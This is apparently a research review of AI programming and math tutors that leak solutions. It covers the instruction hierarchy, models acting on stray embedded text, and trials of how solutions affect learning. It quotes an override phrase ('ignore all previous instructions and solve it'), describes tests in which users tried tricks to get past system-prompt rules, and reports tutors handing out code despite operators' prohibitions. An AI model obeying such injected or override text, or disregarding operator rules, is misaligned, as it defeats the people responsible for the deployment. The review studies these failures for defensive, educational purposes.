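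Larger models often did worse. Among Qwen3 models that answered directly, the average pass rate fell from 66% for the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters (a model's adjustable values), to 38% for the largest, with 235 billion. Dense models of up to about 32 billion parameters, which use all their parameters for every token, did worse when they reasoned first. Reasoning helped the three mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro generally scored higher than the open models, but neither was fully reliable.

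Su and colleagues suggest that larger models are quicker to treat a stray remark as something they should act on. To examine this, they compared how surprising the models found good and bad answers. The measure is *perplexity*, which for an answer of $N$ tokens is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big),$$

where $x_{<i}$ stands for all the text before token $x_i$. Higher perplexity means that the model considers the answer less likely. For the smallest model, answers that had acted on the remarks had 2.24 times the perplexity of correct ones. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the ratio was only 1.30. The difference may be partly an artefact, because all the bad answers came from the largest Qwen3 model, and its bigger relatives might find its writing more natural whatever it contains.

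Applying this to tutors is an inference, because Su and colleagues did not test programming exercises. A model could be more likely to act on an exercise than on a stray remark, because an exercise states a complete task at length and gives the model much more to act on. It could also be less likely to, because the prompt usually makes clear that the exercise is for the student, whereas nothing marks a stray remark as irrelevant.

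OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* makes it more plausible that a model would take the wording of an exercise as an instruction. It treats all unquoted plain text in a message as possible instructions, with the authority of whoever sent the message. Quoted text and file contents have no authority unless a valid instruction gives it to them. If an operator pastes the exercise into the system prompt as plain text, "Write a program" formally has the same authority as the prohibition. The model is also supposed to consider what the operator evidently intends, which should lead it to follow the prohibition, but it has to infer that intent from a prompt that clearer formatting would have made unambiguous.

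This explanation fits the Aalto study better than the one about long prompts. The prompt there included the exercise text, and GPT-3.5 often wrote a solution without finding the student's mistake, which looks a lot like doing the exercise. But the tendency to write complete programs would produce the same behavior. One could separate the two explanations by rewording the exercise as a description ("The program reads numbers until the user types 0"), keeping everything else the same, and comparing the leak rates.

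Su and colleagues also found that training reduced this weakness. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 2,000 examples, rewarding it for completing the task and leaving the remarks alone. Its pass rate rose from 54% to 66% when the task and the text were in one message, and from 60% to 75.5% when the task was in the system prompt.

### When the student asks for what the operator forbids

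Students sometimes ask for the code outright. The model then has conflicting instructions from two people, and developers have to decide in advance which one it should follow. The levels of authority below come from OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec*, with examples from a tutor.

| Level, highest first | Where the instructions come from | In a tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI's fixed rules | Limits that nobody can lift |
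| System | OpenAI's rules for a product or a group of users | Rules for younger users |
| Developer | The operator who builds the application | "Do not give the solution" |
| User | The person typing | "Just give me the code" |
| Guideline | OpenAI's defaults, which context can override | The usual style of a reply |
| No authority | Quoted text, files, output from other software | An exercise in quotation marks |

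OpenAI reserves "system message" for its own text, so it calls a tutor's system prompt a developer message. Developer messages still take priority over the student's messages.

OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that models increasingly need to understand intentions and values in situations that their instructions don't address. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and describes the hierarchy of authority as "fundamentally unchanged". He also points to a longer discussion of following both the letter and the spirit of instructions, and to a new note against getting around a restriction by indirect means. The note might count against a tutor's reply that contains no code but dictates the program line by line in English.

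OpenAI has used tutoring to illustrate this order of precedence since the first version of its Model Spec in 2024. In an example from *Introducing the Model Spec*, the developer tells the model to act as a mathematics tutor for a ninth-grader and to give hints, not the answer. The problem is about a rectangular garden that is 3 metres longer than it is wide, with an area of 40 square metres. The student tells the model to ignore all previous instructions and solve it. OpenAI says the developer's message should take precedence, so the model should help the student set up the equation without revealing that the garden is 5 metres by 8.

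Under this order, a student can override a prohibition that the operator put in the user's message, because a later instruction takes precedence over an earlier one at the same level. If the software sends "do not include corrected code" as part of the student's first message, and the student's second message is "now show me the code", a model that follows the *Model Spec* should show the code, and the leak would be the operator's mistake.

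This describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but the company acknowledges in the 2025 version that they did not yet fully do so. Mu and colleagues found that models also learn the order unevenly. In one of their tests, users asked for things that the rules in the system prompt did not allow, sometimes using deliberate tricks. GPT-4o passed 92% of the cases, GPT-4o mini 80%, Gemini 1.5 Flash 67% and DeepSeek V3 47%. The reasoning model o3-mini passed 94%, only slightly more than GPT-4o, although it had done far better than GPT-4o at keeping track of many rules.

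A conflict of this kind is a well-supported cause of leaks when a student demands the answer. It did not cause the leaks at Aalto, because Hellas and colleagues wrote both the request and the prohibition in the same message and asked only for suggestions, so the two did not conflict. The simulated students of Kopytskyi and colleagues did not press for the answer either, yet GPT-4o still gave the solution away too early in a third of their conversations.

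### From one forbidden word to a whole program

Rana's experiment is the most precise evidence available on why prohibitions fail, but generalizing from one word to a whole program is a large extrapolation. The experiment was in some ways harder than tutoring. The model had to answer a question in one word without using the only correct word, which left it no good answer, whereas a tutor can still give an excellent hint while withholding the code.

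Tutoring is harder in other ways. Rana's model had one chance to break its rule, at the first word of its answer. A tutor's reply may run to 200 words, and a program could begin after almost any sentence. If there are ten natural places to start one, and the model does so with a probability of 5% at each, the chance of at least one program is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. "Corrected code" is also harder to recognise than a forbidden word, because the model has to decide whether a four-line fragment counts. In some leaks, the model may have followed a looser reading of the rule than the teacher intended, which is more a problem of wording than of obedience.

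The models also differ. Qwen2.5-7B dates from 2024 and is far smaller than the systems many tutors now use, and Rana does not assume that larger models behave the same way. The chemistry study by Ahtisham and colleagues allows a rough comparison. GPT-5.6 gave a direct answer to 50.7% of the requests when nothing discouraged it. If every request had the same starting probability, Rana's formula would predict direct answers in 17% of replies once the model was told to withhold them. If GPT-5.6 instead always answered half of the requests directly and never the other half, the formula would predict 25%. GPT-5.6 actually gave no direct answers in 150 replies.

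A newer model probably accounts for some of that difference. But Ahtisham and colleagues also told GPT-5.6 to guide the student toward the solution instead, while Rana's prompts named a forbidden word and gave no alternative.

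## Does seeing the solution harm a student's learning?

A student probably learns less by copying a solution instead of attempting the exercise, but may learn more by studying one after a real attempt. Most of the evidence is indirect. The main trials compare students using an unrestricted model with students using a guarded one or no AI at all, then test everyone without help. None of them randomly assigned only some students to see leaked solutions from a tutor that was supposed to withhold them.

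### A trial in Turkish mathematics classes

The best-known trial appears in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025. The trial took place in autumn 2023 at a large high school in Turkey, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty mathematics classes. In each of four 90-minute sessions, the teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked through practice problems, and then they took a closed-book exam in which each problem closely resembled one they had practised. Both the practice and the exam counted toward their grades.

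The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. The control group used the textbook and course notes. A second group also had GPT Base, a GPT-4 chat window much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which looked the same but was prompted to give hints and not the full solution. The scores below are out of 1 and are adjusted for differences such as earlier grades.

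| Practice with | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| GPT Base | 0.42 (48% higher) | 0.27 (17% lower) |
| GPT Tutor | 0.65 (127% higher) | 0.32 (about the same) |

The size of the harm is fairly uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for GPT Base runs from about 3% to 30% below the control group. The interval for GPT Tutor runs from 9% below to 7% above, so there's no evidence that this guarded tutor improved learning, even though it more than doubled practice scores. The students misjudged both tools. GPT Base users did not think they had learned less, and GPT Tutor users thought they had done significantly better on the exam.

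To compare trials that use different tests, researchers often divide the gap between two groups by the standard deviation $s$, a measure of how widely scores vary:

$$d=\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{AI}}-\bar{x}_{\text{control}}}{s}.$$

For GPT Base, this gives $-0.054/0.277 \approx -0.19$, a small effect by the usual conventions. But it came from only part of each of four 90-minute lessons.

### What the guarded prompt contained

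The two prompts in this trial differed in several ways, so the trial did not isolate the effect of seeing solutions. Bastani and colleagues printed both prompts in an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. The GPT Base prompt contained the problem and told the model to tutor the student and follow the student's instructions carefully. The GPT Tutor prompt told the model to start with as little information as possible, never give the full solution, and not help until the student had shown some work. It also contained the correct answer, the steps leading to it, and teachers' notes on likely mistakes. For a problem about parallel lines, for example, the notes advised asking what the student knew about their slopes, and described how to respond to a student who got the slope wrong.

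The guarded group therefore received fewer solutions, but also more accurate help, a teacher's advice on each problem, and encouragement to attempt it. Any of these differences could have prevented the harm, so the trial does not isolate the effect of withholding solutions.

GPT Base's frequent errors are a serious alternative explanation for the harm. When Bastani and colleagues asked it for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. They still attribute the harm mainly to copying. If faulty reasoning had misled the students, the students should have done worse on the exam problems whose practice versions GPT Base tended to get wrong, and the researchers found no clear sign of that.

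Their estimates do leave some room for errors to matter. In their analysis, the effect of GPT Base on the score for an exam problem is

$$-0.035-0.029\,L-0.099\,A,$$

where $L$ and $A$ are the shares of GPT Base's answers to the matching practice problem that contained errors of logic and of arithmetic. With the average values, $L=0.42$ and $A=0.08$, the formula gives $-0.055$, which is nearly identical to the overall harm. For a model that never made a mistake, it gives $-0.035$, or about two-thirds of the harm. But none of the three numbers is statistically distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level, so this is only a rough guide.

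The chat logs support the copying explanation more directly. Students with GPT Base most often asked for the answer, whereas those with GPT Tutor increasingly asked for help or offered their own attempts. This also makes the trial less like a leak, because the students with GPT Base were mostly given answers they had asked for. A student who wants a hint and receives eleven lines of code might be more willing to study the code than someone who was trying to avoid the work. But the student who wanted a hint might also have solved the problem alone, and has now lost the chance to do so.

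Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, said they had tested one tool with "fairly simple prompt engineering" (Dolan, 2026, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). They also measured only short-term results at one school, when chatbots were still new.

### When the answers are always right

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials, two of them on fractions, with 1,222 people in total. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar and could type "answer?" to get the answer. Its prompt contained the solution to each problem, which largely prevented wrong answers. After about a dozen problems, the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone solved three more problems alone.

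In the first trial, people who had used the AI solved 57% of the final problems, against 74% for the control group. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, and the AI could help weak participants reach that threshold. The rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 with AI. For the second trial, the researchers screened people with a short test before the AI was available, and the gap was smaller, at 71% with AI against 77% without ($d=-0.20$, 95% confidence interval $-0.36$ to $-0.03$). The second result is more trustworthy, and it's almost exactly the same size as the harm in Turkey.

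Afterwards, the participants in the second trial reported how they had used the AI:

| Use of the AI | People | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly to get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Control group, no AI | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People chose how to use the AI, so the table does not establish that answers are harmful and hints are not. People who ignored the AI (third row) practised under nearly the same conditions as the control group, yet they solved 12 percentage points more of the final problems. The AI can hardly have caused that, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, even though the groups' scores on the earlier test did not differ significantly. Differences in ability or motivation could also explain the gap between those who took answers and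 those who took hints. The same problem affects *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), in which people who chose to ask for AI help with logic puzzles later solved fewer per minute on their own.

In both groups of the fraction trials, anyone who submitted a wrong answer then saw the correct solution. The control group therefore saw solutions too, but only after an attempt. This makes the trials closer to a comparison of solutions on request with solutions after an attempt than a comparison of solutions with no solutions.

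The trials also lasted only about 15 minutes each, and participants received the same pay however well they did. Liu and colleagues suggest that some of the drop may reflect people becoming less willing to try. In the first trial, people who had used the AI skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% in the control group, but in the second the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

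### Programming with AI and without it

The trials with programmers are smaller, and most test access to AI in general. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) gave beginners at the University of New South Wales 30 minutes to complete three short C programs. One group had ChatGPT, running GPT-4.5, and the other had Google search with its AI features turned off. The analysis covers 55 students.

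The ChatGPT group wrote better programs than the group that used Google, scoring 89% against 69%. Both groups then answered ten questions about the tasks without access to their code. The ChatGPT group scored 41% and the Google group 53%. After 48 hours, the scores were 39% and 52% ($d$ of about $-0.8$). Both groups forgot at about the same rate, so the difference arose during the session. When asked two days later to write down a line of code they had submitted, 41% of the ChatGPT group could not recall any part of one, compared with 4% of the Google group.

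The effect is large, but the test measured a narrow kind of learning. Some questions covered general programming concepts, and others covered details of the submitted programs, which people remember better if they wrote them. Nobody had to write a new program without help. The ChatGPT group also spent an average of only 16 minutes on the tasks, compared with 24 for the other group, so they may have remembered less partly because they practised less. An earlier trial with people learning Python, which Bergh and Vassar summarise, found that AI improved their coding and made no significant difference to what they retained, either immediately or a week later.

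*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 people who already programmed in Python, most of whom had done so for several years. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half of them had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full, correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. Those with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average ($d=-0.74$), which is about 15% of the available points, though Shen and Tamkin report a 17% difference. They were not significantly faster at the tasks on average.

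The gap was widest on questions about debugging. People without the assistant had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which is the kind of practice that a rule against giving solutions is meant to protect. But the trial does not measure the effect of solutions alone, because only 16 of the 25 AI users whose screens the researchers could review had the assistant write any code. The others only asked questions, and they still count toward the group's average.

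### A coach that gave no code

In *AI Literacy over Tool Design*, Azimi (2026) randomly assigned 33 master's students in a data analytics course to use either an AI coach that did not generate code or any AI tools they liked for seven weeks. The coach's hints moved from general to specific. Students could request up to 25 hints and use AI for up to 15 minutes per session, had to label any code that came from AI, and wrote a short reflection at the end.

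The two groups did equally well on assignments and made similar gains on a test of concepts. Azimi concludes that the design of the tool mattered less than students' ability to manage their own use of AI. The trial is too small to support this. For a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the difference must be at least about

$$d_{\min}\approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}},$$

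where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the two groups. With 16 and 17 students, this is almost a full standard deviation, about five times the harm that Bastani and colleagues found. Azimi reports no statistical tests for this reason.

The groups were not fully separate, either. A few students with the coach admitted looking at the screens of classmates who had unrestricted AI, and some used unrestricted tools at home. The assignments also did not test what students could do without AI, which is where the Turkish trial found the harm. A hint-only tutor might make little difference when students can easily open ChatGPT, but this trial was too small to rule out a benefit.

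### Solutions that teach

Education researchers have long known that solutions can help beginners. A *worked example* is a problem with its full solution, and experiments have often found that novices learn more from studying worked examples than from solving the same problems unaided. The usual explanation is that people can hold only a few things in mind at once. A beginner struggling with Python's syntax, the loop and the case of no numbers may have no attention left to learn the general idea. The advantage of worked examples tends to shrink as learners become more expert, and can reverse. Hellas and colleagues noted that model solutions have legitimate uses in teaching.

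A leaked solution gives away the exercise itself, so unlike a worked example, it leaves the student nothing to practise on unless the teacher sets another exercise. A worked example for the averaging exercise might be a finished program that finds the largest number entered and handles the case of no numbers. After studying it, the student would still have to write the averaging program.

Some experiments have found that AI-written explanations help even when they come with the answer. In *Math Education with Large Language Models*, Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) gave people high-school mathematics problems to practise on, then tested them on similar ones without help. The 1,200 participants in the first experiment either tried each problem before seeing the answer or saw the answer first. They received either the answer alone or the answer with an explanation from GPT-4. Those with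 explanations did better on the test, especially if they had tried the problems first.

In a second experiment, explanations with mistakes still helped more than the answer alone, but less than correct explanations. The Decoder's *From AI to A+* points out that the first experiment covered only short-term learning and multiple-choice questions, and that the researchers did not compare GPT-4's explanations with ordinary textbook ones.

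A more basic limit is that every group saw the correct answer. The experiments show that an answer with an explanation is better than an answer alone, but not whether either is better than a hint that withholds the answer. A leaked solution that explains what was wrong with the student's code should help more than code alone, but the solutions that GPT-3.5 wrote at Aalto often lacked that explanation.

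Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, included a control group that got no help. Among 274 people practising algebra or statistics, those who got ChatGPT's help learned significantly more than the control group, and about as much as those who got help written by human tutors.

The clearest opposing result comes from *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026). One learning session raised the test scores of students without AI by 1.02 standard deviations, and access to AI added about a quarter of that. A smaller gain remained a week later. Students with AI were also more likely to break the rules on the first test, which may have inflated the first result. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews the trial and notes that the gains were concentrated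 among students who asked the AI to explain concepts. Those who had it generate text lost their gains when they could no longer use it. Students again chose how to use the AI, so differences between the students may explain some of this pattern.

AI access clearly doesn't always harm learning, and its effect seems to depend on how and when students use it.

### Before or after an attempt

Kumar and colleagues' result and the design of the fraction trials both suggest that solutions are more useful after an attempt. *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (Singh, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) tested the timing of AI help directly, but for a different activity. In this study, 97 graduate students in an online data science course were asked to write hints for someone else's faulty program. One group worked alone, another could look at a GPT-4 hint at any time, and a third wrote a hint first,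 then saw GPT-4's and revised their own.

The students who saw the AI's hint last wrote the best hints and found more mistakes than those who worked alone. They also spent more than twice as long on the first of the two assignments. But the three groups didn't differ significantly on a test at the end of the course. With about 32 students in each group, the formula above gives a minimum detectable difference of 0.7 standard deviations, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The trial also can't show whether solutions do harm, because every student saw a correct program next to the faulty one. It tested when to offer AI help, and the help was deliberately of uneven quality.

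"After an attempt" is harder for a tutor to define than it sounds. The student in the averaging exercise has written and run eight lines, but may not have attempted the missing part. If the tutor supplies the four-line fragment now, the student sees the solution to that part before trying it. A rule that releases the solution once the student has submitted any code would allow this. A stricter rule could require an attempt at the specific problem the tutor has just pointed out.

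### Copying or studying

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the people who had AI and sorted them by how they used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code and pasted it in | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it repeatedly find errors or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
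| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |

The people in the first and fourth rows all received finished code, but the two who then asked questions about it scored more than twice as high as the four who didn't. This fits the idea that a solution does harm mainly when it replaces thinking. With groups this small, the difference could also be chance, or the two may have been more curious.

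The four people in the third row got the lowest scores of all, although they relied on the assistant for debugging and not for writing whole programs. A tutor that never shows a program but always finds the bug may still do much of the work the student needs to practise.

*AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024) found a similar pattern among people learning to program. In two laboratory experiments, access to a language model had no significant effect on learning overall. But students who used it to generate solutions covered more topics and understood each less well, while those who asked for explanations understood them better. These comparisons were exploratory, and again the students chose how to use the model.

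The researchers also followed 113 students in two graduate Python courses in spring 2023. They compared each homework answer with 50 solutions written by ChatGPT and measured its similarity to the closest one. They also used ChatGPT's outages to help separate the tool's effect from differences between students. Relying on ChatGPT's solutions led to worse results later in the course. This is some of the most relevant evidence on copied code, although similarity to ChatGPT's code is only an indirect sign that a student used it.

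Fan points out that researchers can randomly assign a tool, but that nobody in the reviewed trials randomly assigned how much of the thinking students did. The tool doesn't determine this, because a student can read hints passively or check a full solution line by line. It's plausible that copying is what harms learning, and the results are fairly consistent with that, but the trials have not established it.

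### Beginners and more advanced students

Lehmann and colleagues found that access to language models helped students with more prior knowledge and harmed those with less, whereas research on worked examples suggests that beginners should gain most from seeing solutions. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports a pattern similar to Lehmann's among 10,419 users of the programming contest site Codeforces. Signs of AI-reliant practice were linked to slower improvement among ordinary users but not among those on the rosters of elite competitions. Those data are observational, so weaker programmers may have turned to AI because they were already struggling.

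The two bodies of research may not conflict. In a typical worked-example experiment, the researchers choose the examples, give students time to study them and often follow each one with a similar problem. A student with a chatbot has to arrange all of this alone. Bergh and Vassar review research finding that stronger students are more likely to question the AI's suggestions, while struggling students more often accept them unchanged. Beginners could therefore gain the most from studying a solution and lose the most by just pasting it, but this is an inference from separate studies.

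### When the exercise counts toward a grade

Grades give students an obvious reason to paste in a leaked solution, but none of the trials compared graded with ungraded work, so they don't show how much grades affect copying. Students in Turkey copied answers when their practice work counted toward their grades, and most people with AI in the second fraction trial copied answers even though nothing depended on the result. Removing the marks from an exercise might therefore reduce copying without ending it.

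A teacher who judges a leaking tutor by homework marks could see improvement even if students are learning less. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compares students' results on mathematics problems that AI can easily answer with their results on problems it can't, before and after ChatGPT's release. On supervised tests after the release, students did worse on the problems AI can easily answer, relative to the others. On unsupervised tests, their odds of a correct answer rose by 85%, probably because many of them were using AI during the test.

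## What goes wrong when a tutor withholds too much?

Students who can't get enough help from a tutor can open ChatGPT in another tab, where the model has no instructions to withhold solution code. Those who stay may face one question after another until they give up. The evidence that strict tutors frustrate students is fairly good, but there is less on how many students leave for other chatbots. None of the studies below clearly shows that students learn less from a strict tutor than from a lenient one.

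### A button that shows the solution

Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations when using AI Teaching Assistants*, let students choose between guarded and unguarded help. In three short exercises, 885 students in a 2024 C course at an Australasian university wrote a function that tests whether a number is prime and repaired two faulty functions. A GPT-4o tutor, instructed not to provide code, explained concepts and syntax. After starting a chat, students could also press "See Solution" to have the model write out the answer with an explanation.

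Half the students pressed the button at least once, and 14% pressed it on all three exercises. Those who pressed it on all three averaged 66 on the course's supervised pen-and-paper exams, compared with 73 for those who never pressed it.

This gap doesn't show that the button lowered anyone's marks. Students chose whether to press it, and Kapoor and colleagues think it likely that struggling students simply needed the solutions more. The lab exercises were worth only 0.1% of the course grade. They came in week 9 of a 12-week course, and the exam mark averaged two midterms and a final, so students had probably sat at least one of these exams before they saw the button. Students who looked at one solution averaged 72 and those who looked at two averaged 73, practically the same as those who looked at none.

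Students most often said they used the button because they were stuck or wanted to check their work. Others were short of time, and a few were curious about what the model would write. Some admitted to laziness, and one asked the course not to "give us the option to be lazy". Many who never pressed it thought they would learn more alone or found the guarded tutor good enough. Some felt looking would be cheating, although the course allowed it.

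*Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* cites the 50% figure as evidence that students leave tutors that withhold help. This evidence is weak because staff had demonstrated the button in class and told students they were welcome to use it. The guarded tutor also didn't receive the exercise text, so students had to describe the exercise to get useful hints. In the first exercise, the instructions told students to begin by asking for the code, which the tutor's prompt told it not to give.

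### Four tutors that all withheld the solution

In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026) used versions of the same three exercises in a randomised trial with 132 students in a Python course at an American university. All four of their GPT-4o tutors were told not to give full solutions. Two gave brief, direct explanations. The other two were Socratic and replied only with guiding questions. One tutor of each kind received the exercise and the student's current code, and the other received only the chat.

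| Tutor | Students | Rating for help with completing tasks (out of 5) | Messages per exercise | Fully explained a bug afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, with the code | 37 | 4.27 | 4.1 | 67% |
| Direct, chat only | 32 | 4.16 | 4.7 | 61% |
| Socratic, chat only | 33 | 4.12 | 11.1 | 50% |
| Socratic, with the code | 30 | 3.53 | 5.1 | 48% |

The differences in the ratings were statistically significant. Surprisingly, the Socratic tutor did worse when it had the student's code. Perhaps students lose patience with questions sooner when the tutor clearly has what it needs to answer, but the trial didn't test this.

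In the lowest-rated group, 23% of students (7 of 30) used an outside chatbot, compared with 9–15% in the other three. This difference could easily be due to chance ($p=0.48$). Of the 20 students who used an outside chatbot, 17 complained of inadequate guidance, and one called the tutor "super rigid". The true share could be higher, because the analysis excluded students who never used the assigned tutor, and some of them may have gone straight to ChatGPT.

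The comprehension results are just as uncertain. After the exercises, students tried to explain the bug in the third one, where the function read past the edge of a grid. About 64% of those with a direct tutor explained it fully, compared with 49% of those with a Socratic one. The margin of error on that 15-point gap is about 17 points, so there may be no real difference. The question also covered only one bug, which nearly all of the students had just fixed. It doesn't measure who would find a similar bug a month later, when advocates of Socratic teaching would expect to see the benefit.

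None of the tutors was supposed to give full solutions, so the trial compares ways of withholding them. Students rated both direct tutors above 4. Apparently, a teacher can withhold solutions without annoying most of the class, as long as the tutor explains things.

### What students and instructors say about switching

In *Relying on LLMs*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 computer science students and six instructors in China. All six students who described using a chatbot for quizzes opposed restrictions on answers, and two said they would switch models if one refused. Three of the nine who used a chatbot to build programming projects said they would abandon a model that restricted code.

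Five of the six instructors wanted the tutor to withhold solutions and ask guiding questions by default when students solve quizzes, including programming quizzes. One argued that an optional "study mode" does little, because students who only want the answer will not turn it on. The instructors were more tolerant with larger projects. One instructor prohibited copied code in courses that teach a programming language but encouraged it in software engineering, where coding is only part of the work.

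The instructors knew that a default can't keep students from opening another chatbot. One suggested that the tutor promise at the start to provide the correct solution at the end, so that students have a reason to stay. These are the opinions of a few people, and the instructors gave theirs after reading a summary of what the students did. But the suggestion is sensible, and it requires a rule for when to provide the solution.

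### When another question no longer helps

The chemistry tutor that Ahtisham and colleagues studied had instructions to give more specific hints after each wrong answer, but it sometimes kept asking questions instead. Across 1,260 real sessions, students who had just become stuck got their next reply fully correct 40% of the time, compared with 19% for students who had been stuck for six turns or more.

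Students recovered about 20 percentage points more often when the tutor responded to the first sign of trouble with a question from its script. By the fourth turn, this advantage had shrunk to 3 points, while the advantage for addressing the student's error had grown from 5 points to 12. After one scripted question had failed, students recovered 28% of the time when the tutor asked another and 40% of the time when the tutor addressed the error.

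A fifth of the sessions ended before the student had carried out any of the solution. In those sessions, the conversation kept returning to which concepts were relevant. The same could happen with the averaging exercise if the tutor kept asking what happens when the user types 0 first. The tutor could instead tell the student that `count` is still 0 at the last line, where the program divides by it, and leave the student to write the `if` statement.

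These are associations in logs, so they don't prove that changing approach causes recovery. Students still stuck at the fourth turn also differ from those who recovered at the second. Recovery was slightly lower with direct answers at every stage, so the data don't support handing over the answer. That result may partly come from how recovery was measured, because a student who has just received the answer may have no reason to state it again.

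*Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* tested escalating help with 131 adults, who each completed three Python tasks with three different tutors, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5. One tutor answered any request and one only asked questions. The third asked about one decision at a time, such as whether a surcharge applies before or after a discount. Each hint it gave was more specific than the last, and after three failed hints it made the decision itself.

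| | Answers on request | Escalates | Only asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frustration (out of 5) | 2.02 | 2.44 | 2.73 |
| Lines of code the tutor wrote per session | 15.4 | 25.3 | 4.5 |
| Complete programs in the chat per session | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.19 |

The escalating tutor was less frustrating than the question-only tutor, though equal numbers of participants named each as the most frustrating of the three. The paper also reports that the escalating tutor gave the full answer in only 6% of sessions, against 16% for the question-only tutor. But for these two tutors, the figures count only emergency releases, which were allowed when a learner gave up or had been through too many rounds of help. As the last row shows, the escalating tutor wrote complete programs as often as the unrestricted one. It was supposed to do so only after working through the open decisions with the learner, but a teacher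 who wants no complete programs would still count many of these as leaks. The experiment did not test afterwards what participants had learned.

Stricter withholding can also make students less engaged. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026) describes live experiments with Khanmigo, Khan Academy's tutor for schoolchildren. One change cut the rate at which Khanmigo gave away final answers by about 85%. It also cut cognitive engagement, a measure of whether students reason with the tutor or just ask for the answer, by 18%. The researchers suspect that students who no longer got the answer kept asking for it. They report no significant change in how often students got the next question right. Reducing giveaways doesn't always reduce engagement, since a switch from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 cut giveaways by 97% with no reported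 loss of engagement.

### Release after a number of attempts

A tutor can withhold the solution at first and release it later, and there are several possible rules for when to release it. None of these studies compared the rules with one another.

Khanmigo uses about the simplest rule, which lets students discuss the correct answer once they have submitted their own. This assumes that the submission was a real attempt, but on a multiple-choice question, students can just guess.

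The escalating tutor used a more careful version. If $r_t$ is the level of help on the current decision, then after each round of help

$$r_{t+1}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the learner made use of the help}\\ r_t+1 & \text{if not,}\end{cases}$$

and the tutor settles the decision once $r$ exceeds 3. The solution therefore comes out in pieces, and only where the learner is stuck. A learner who makes progress returns to the lightest hints.

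This assumes that software can recognise an attempt. In the experiment, relevance mattered more than length or detail. The tutor later had to give way on 29% of the decisions still open when a learner's message addressed the decision at hand, and on 40% when it addressed something else, though the second figure is based on only 72 decisions. So a counter should probably accept a message only if it is about the right part of the program, whatever its length.

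This rule has the most support of the four. Kumar and colleagues found that explained answers helped most when people had tried the problem first. Judging by the chemistry logs, help should probably become more specific when a tutor's questions don't work. Learners also seem to like this approach. School students in *Towards SocratiCode* (2026), a four-week design study, preferred several tries and small hints before a full answer. But nobody has shown that three attempts is a better limit than two or six.

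### Release after the deadline

Releasing the solution only after the deadline is easy to enforce and treats everyone alike, and by then nobody can copy it for marks. But this helps stuck students only if they can wait and will come back to read the solution. None of these studies tested the rule, and there is some reason to doubt that either condition holds. Four students interviewed by Lin and colleagues said that when a deadline was close, they copied quiz answers and never looked at them again.

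In the course that Kapoor and colleagues studied, the weakest quarter of students made 52% of their solution requests on the last day, compared with 8% for the strongest quarter. A tutor that refused these requests would give the weakest students most of their refusals when they had little time left to struggle. The weakest students also made 52% of their submissions that day, and about half of all students used the button for requesting solutions whether they started early or late, so the data don't show that deadlines made students want solutions. A deadline rule probably works best for graded exercises, with generous hints before the deadline.

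### Release by demonstrated mastery

Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, propose that a tutor should give a direct answer only to students who already know everything the question requires. They start from a map of concepts in which arrows run from each concept to those that build on it. For a question $q$, $\mathrm{Req}(q)$ is the set of concepts needed to solve it, together with all their prerequisites. If $s$ is the set of concepts the student has mastered, the rule is

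$$g(q,s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \mathrm{Req}(q)\subseteq s\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

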